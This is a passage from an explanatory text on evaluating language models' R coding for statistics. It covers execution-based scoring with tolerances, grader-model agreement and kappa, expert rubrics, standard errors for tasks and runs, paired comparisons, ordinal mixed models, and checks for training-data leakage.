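Claude Sonnet 4 used `position = "fill"`, which makes every bar the same height. The failure is silent because the code draws a tidy chart without an error. The same model then graded the answer and marked it incorrect, citing the guidance. A grader is much more likely to catch a mistake that the guidance describes.

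The guidance itself contains a silent bug, because the third change in the table is wrong. It calculates proportions separately for each of the eight levels of clarity and stacks them. The bar for the "Ideal" cut therefore reaches about 3.4, when it should reach 0.40 because 21,551 of the 53,940 diamonds have that cut. A grader that follows the guidance would give this answer full marks, so whoever writes the guidance should run every answer the guidance accepts. Couch also recommends reading the first few rounds of marks closely and revising the guidance where it has led to wrong marks.

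In late 2025, Altman and Couch, in *Which AI model writes the best R code?*, published these scores on An R Eval, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the grader:

| Model | Correct | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | $1.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.7% | $1.02 |
| GPT-5 | 66.7% | $1.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 64.4% | $4.80 |
| Gemini 3 | 64.4% | $2.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.2% | $1.02 |
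| GPT-5.1 | 48.3% | $0.30 |

These are the latest scores in a written report, but all seven models now have successors. Posit's web app has results for newer models, but its grader is now Claude 4.6 Sonnet, so its scores aren't strictly comparable with the ones above.

The percentages are consistent with 87 answers per model, or three runs of 29 problems. If so, Opus 4.5 beat Sonnet 4.5 by only three answers. GPT-5.1 did worse than the older GPT-5, perhaps because it reasoned less. GPT-5.1 produced about 26,000 tokens, while GPT-5 produced about 168,000. A difference between two models' scores may therefore come from their settings.

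Running such a test is cheap. In August 2025, Altman and Couch spent about $19 to test 12 models. Most of the effort in a private evaluation goes into writing good tasks and checking the answers.

### Scoring by running the code

The most direct way to score a script is to run it and compare its result with the reference answer, as RStatBench does. This function does so for a single number:

```r
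is_right <- function(result, reference, tol = 1e-6) {
  isTRUE(all.equal(reference, as.numeric(result),
                   tolerance = tol))
}
is_right(2.67, 8/3)
#> FALSE
is_right(2.67, 8/3, tol = 0.005)
#> TRUE
is_right(3, 8/3, tol = 0.15)
#> TRUE
```

The tolerance is the largest relative difference that counts as a match. The first call rejects a correct answer because the model rounded it, and the last call accepts the wrong result produced by the recycling bug. The analyst should state in the request how many decimals to report, and set the tolerance to allow for that much rounding and no more. For a method that uses random numbers, the analyst can run the reference script with several seeds and base the tolerance on how much the results vary.

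Faulty code can pass even a strict tolerance because a wrong formula can give almost the right number, as it did in the London eye study. Asking for the number of rows and the model formula along with the final estimate makes such matches easier to detect.

Executed comparison is also harder when a task has several right answers. If the request doesn't say whether to pool the sites, both 2.67 and 5 are defensible, and a scorer that accepts only one will mark the other wrong. The analyst can make the request more specific or store every acceptable answer with the interpretation of the request that justifies it.

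Having a model write the scoring tests can make this problem worse. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models wrote tests for short programming problems from a description alone. The tests rejected at least 94% of wrong solutions, but they accepted only 19% to 42% of correct ones. Many of the tests failed even the reference solution. The tests that accepted the reference solution rejected fewer than 5% of the other correct solutions, so running the tests on the reference solution first is a quick way to filter out bad tests.

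A pass-or-fail score also hides the size of an error. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT Codex 5.2 to write 20 separate scripts for one task from a 2016 statistics competition. Each script had to estimate a treatment's effect in 7,700 data sets. The organisers had simulated the outcomes, so they knew the true effects.

Three scripts failed to run. Of the other 17, eight were about as accurate as the middle-ranked human entries, and five had extreme errors. In two of those five, the typical error was more than 100 billion times the outcome's standard deviation.

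One of these two scripts produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect close to 95% of the time, but only because the intervals were about 75 billion standard deviations wide on average. Scoring on coverage alone would have ranked this script among the best.

### Scoring with a grader model

A grader model can mark work that is hard to reduce to a number, such as a plot or an explanation, and it can recognise a correct answer that nobody listed. But if it only reads the code, it can miss the same silent bugs as a human reader or the model that wrote the code, such as `filter(site == c("A", "B"))`, which can drop rows that should be kept.

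Studies have found that graders agree fairly well with other ways of marking. *Can LLM Coding Agents Reason About Time Series?* (2026) reports that its best grader agreed with hand-assigned labels 90.3% of the time. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* compared models' verdicts on whether code was correct with the results of running it. The models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 0.74 to 0.90. The lower end of that range is weak, because a grader that accepted everything would score 0.67 if half of the solutions were correct.

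Agreement can also be high simply because most answers are right. Suppose 90 of 100 scripts are correct and 10 fail silently. A grader that marks everything correct agrees with the truth 90% of the time and finds none of the silent failures. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

The grader that accepts everything has a kappa of 0. Another grader might accept 86 of the 90 correct scripts and catch 6 of the 10 silent failures. It agrees with the truth 92% of the time and would be expected to agree 82% of the time by chance, so its kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56. This grader is clearly better, even though its agreement rate is only two points higher than the first grader's and it still misses 4 of the 10 silent failures.

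*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) used kappa to measure how well graders' verdicts agreed with test results. It found that graders sometimes rejected correct code for being inefficient, although they hadn't been asked to judge efficiency. Guidance for a grader should therefore include what to ignore as well as what to judge.

When people are the standard of comparison, their disagreements with each other limit what a grader's agreement with them can show. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compares graders with a human baseline and reports agreement separately for items where people agreed and items where they didn't. If two statisticians agree on 85% of scripts, a grader that agrees with one of them on 85% of scripts does as well on this measure as the other statistician.

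A grader may also favour models from its own company. This bias was possible in *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (Hughes and Alexander, 2026), where Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded projects by several models and gave Claude Opus 4.6 the highest marks. Hughes and Alexander checked both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 against marks from human experts and got consistent results.

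Before relying on a grader, an analyst can test it on scripts with known silent bugs. These are easy to create, for example by changing `%in%` to `==` in a reference script. The share of these bugs the grader catches is more informative than its overall agreement. For numerical tasks, it is better to run the code, compare its output with the reference script's, and use the grader only for what that comparison can't settle.

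### Scoring with experts

Experts can judge whether a method suits the question, which numerical comparisons and short guidance don't fully capture. In the *Fish and Fisheries* study, researchers gave an agent three tasks: a regression of fish abundance on coral habitat, a growth curve, and a calculation of how much catch each young fish eventually yields. They tested four models, counting Kimi K2 twice because they accessed it in two ways, and ran each task ten times. They then scored the accuracy, code and written report against a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each.

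The experts found errors that would be easy to miss in a polished report. Both Claude models repeatedly applied natural mortality to the youngest fish despite explicit instructions not to, which changed the estimated catch. None of the agents checked whether the regression's explanatory variables were strongly related to each other, although they were. The researchers had deliberately left this standard check out of the instructions. A scorer that only compared coefficients with a reference could not have detected that the check was missing.

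Expert marking takes a lot of time. *StatLLM* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings of 621 scripts, one from each of three older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1) for each of 207 tasks in SAS, a commercial statistics program. Nine raters marked the scripts without knowing which model had written them. Three rated the code, three whether it ran, and three the output. The evaluation took hundreds of hours, according to a companion article, *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Statistical Programming* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2025).

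These ratings tell us little about how well current models write R, but they do show that textual similarity, though easy to compute, is a poor substitute for expert scoring. Song and colleagues used eight measures of textual similarity to compare each script with a correct one. The measures correlated only weakly with the experts' total scores (0.16 to 0.37). One reason is probably that a wrong script can differ from the right one by a single character, while two correct scripts may share few words.

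Rubrics can also give too much credit to code that merely runs. In StatLLM, any script that ran without errors or warnings got 10 of the 50 points, even if its result was wrong. Hughes and Alexander's rubric has 17 categories, including the title, the abstract and the citations, but no category devoted to whether the numbers are right. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85% on it, but that score covers the whole project and isn't the probability that its results are correct. An expert rubric for R analysis should score the correctness of the result separately.

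### How many tasks and runs are enough?

A model's score on 30 tasks is only an estimate of how it would do on all similar tasks. If it succeeds on 80% of them, the standard error is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) ≈ 0.073

If a model succeeds on 80% of 30 tasks, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so its true success rate could easily be anywhere from about 65% to 95%. If two models with similar scores are tested on separate sets of 30 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 10 points, so a 5-point gap is very weak evidence that one is better.

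Three runs of one task provide less information than one run each of three tasks, because results from the same task tend to resemble each other. *Claude 4 and R Coding* (Couch, 2025) shows Claude Sonnet 4's marks on three runs of the same problems. On one problem it was correct twice and partially correct once, and on another it was partially correct twice and incorrect once. The marks varied between runs, but the model clearly did better on the first problem.

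The formula for people in the same village, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, applies here too, with *m* runs of a task in place of *m* people. If the success rate is 80% and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.6, the standard errors are:

| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 30 | 7.3 points |
| 30 | 3 | 90 | 6.3 points |
| 30 | 20 | 600 | 5.8 points |
| 90 | 1 | 90 | 4.2 points |

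Running each task 20 times instead of 3 barely improves the estimate of a model's performance, but tripling the number of tasks improves it a lot. Ruby on Rails (2026), which evaluates models on code for its web framework, likewise found that 20 runs per task were no better than 3.

Repeating a task a few times is still useful because it shows whether a model is reliable on it. Someone who had asked for only one of Perrett and colleagues' 20 scripts could have got a respectable analysis, a crash or an error of 100 billion standard deviations. The *Fish and Fisheries* study also found that accuracy varied substantially between runs.

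To show that silent failures are very rare, an analyst needs many more tasks. If a model's true rate of silent failure were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent tasks would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If 300 tasks produce no silent failures, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that the silent failure rate is below 1%. This follows from the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* tasks without a failure. With 30 tasks, the limit is about 10%. If one task fails silently, the analyst needs about 470 tasks to show that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence.

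The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent, so running 30 tasks ten times each doesn't count as 300 tasks. It also assumes that the scorer catches every silent failure. If the scorer catches only half, 300 clean results support an upper limit of 2% on the silent failure rate instead of 1%.

### Comparing models task by task

When two models attempt the same tasks, the analyst can compare them on each task, which removes much of the variation in difficulty. Suppose model A gets 85 of 100 tasks right and model B gets 80:

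| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 77 | 8 |
| A wrong | 3 | 12 |

The 89 tasks on which both succeed or both fail don't help to decide which model is better. Only the other 11 do, and A wins 8 of them. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate sets of tasks gives the 5-point difference a standard error of 5.4 points. Comparing task by task reduces it to 3.3 points. A simple test asks how often a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would arise if the models were equally good:

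```r
binom.test(8, 11)$p.value
#> 0.2265625
```

It would happen 23% of the time, so even 100 tasks don't settle which model is better.

This test works for one run per task and a right-or-wrong mark. Kuhn and Couch (2025), in *Analyzing LLM Evaluations*, propose an ordinal mixed model for repeated runs and partial credit. "Ordinal" means that the marks have an order, from incorrect through partially correct to correct, without assuming that the steps between them are equal. "Mixed" means that the model includes an effect for each task, which accounts for the similarity between runs of the same task. In simplified form:

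log(P(mark ≥ c) / P(mark < c)) = a_c + b_model + u_task

Here *c* is either "partially correct" or "correct", and *a_c* sets how hard it is to reach that mark. A higher *b_model* means a better model, and a higher *u_task* means an easier task. The R package ordinal fits it in one line:

```r
library(ordinal)
fit <- clmm(score ~ model + (1 | id), data = results)
```

Kuhn and Couch applied this to 25 R problems, with three runs each for GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude's odds of a higher mark were 1.73 times those of GPT-4.1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 3.26. If GPT-4.1 had a 50% chance of getting a problem fully right, Claude's chance would be about 63%, but the interval runs from 48% to 77%. A test for any difference among the three models had a p-value of 0.27.

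A Bayesian version of the analysis gave a 92.3% probability that Claude was better than GPT-4.1. Someone who has to choose between the two could reasonably choose Claude on this evidence, but it would be wrong to report that the test established a clear difference.

The statistical model assumes that, apart from differences in general ability, a task is equally hard for every language model. But one language model may be good at joins and another at regressions. Adding a separate task effect for each language model allows for this, and leaving it out can make the confidence intervals too narrow.

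The same method can treat silent failures as the worst outcome. The analyst can order the marks as silent failure, loud failure and correct, instead of incorrect, partially correct and correct. A model whose code stops with an error then ranks above one whose code returns a wrong number.

### When models have already seen the problems

A model may do well on a public problem because the problem and its answer were in its training data. This is called leakage. An R Eval is exposed to it because many of its problems come from public web pages and the package that contains the answers is also public. The diamonds problem, for example, comes from a website with solutions to textbook exercises.

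Rising scores are therefore hard to interpret. Posit's original bluffbench tested whether models describe a plot accurately when it contradicts their expectations. In its hardest version, Posit secretly altered well-known data sets before the model plotted them. Posit reports that the best score rose from 9% for a model released in March 2025 to 73% for one released in June 2026, and warns that newer models may have seen the evaluation in training. But when Posit secretly altered data in new, more realistic sessions, the changes no longer misled current models, so at least part of the improvement seems to be real.

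One way to check for leakage is to ask for the answer without providing the data. A model that gives the exact estimate must have remembered it or made a lucky guess. In *Trusting your LLM*, Nigenda, Dotter and Burns (2026) tested models on 35 tasks using data from a large US survey, with and without access to the data and the ability to run code. Error rates were substantial without the data, and accuracy rose sharply when the models could analyse it.

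Another check is to change the data. If an analyst adds 3 to every drug score in `visits`, the correct difference rises from 2.67 to 5.67. A model that still reports 2.67 is repeating an answer it has seen. To detect whether a model has memorised the right code, the analyst has to change the question instead, because that code also works on the new data.

The best protection is to use tasks that have never been public. Perrett and colleagues chose their competition partly because the entrants' code had not been released. An analyst's own projects have the same advantage if the data, requests and answers stay off the web. Before sending them to a model, the analyst should check that the provider won't use them for training. It also helps to hold some tasks back, because an analyst who keeps adjusting prompts to score better on the same 30 tasks can end up with prompts that suit only those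 tasks.

### Why a good score doesn't certify a script

A score is an average over many tasks, so models with the same score can behave very differently. A model that scores 80% might have an 80% chance of success on every task, or it might always succeed on 24 of 30 tasks and always fail on the other 6. In the second case, a script for a task like those six is almost certainly wrong. Running each task several times helps distinguish these patterns, but someone with a new task may not know whether it resembles the 24 or the 6.

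The new task may also be unlike anything in the evaluation. Agents did far worse on the specialised tasks in RStatBench than on the common tasks tested by Galiani and colleagues. The real data may have duplicates or odd spellings that the test data lacked, and the real request may be vaguer.

A model's evaluation score is useful because it gives the starting odds that a new script is wrong. The evaluation didn't cover that script, so only checks on the script itself can lower those odds.
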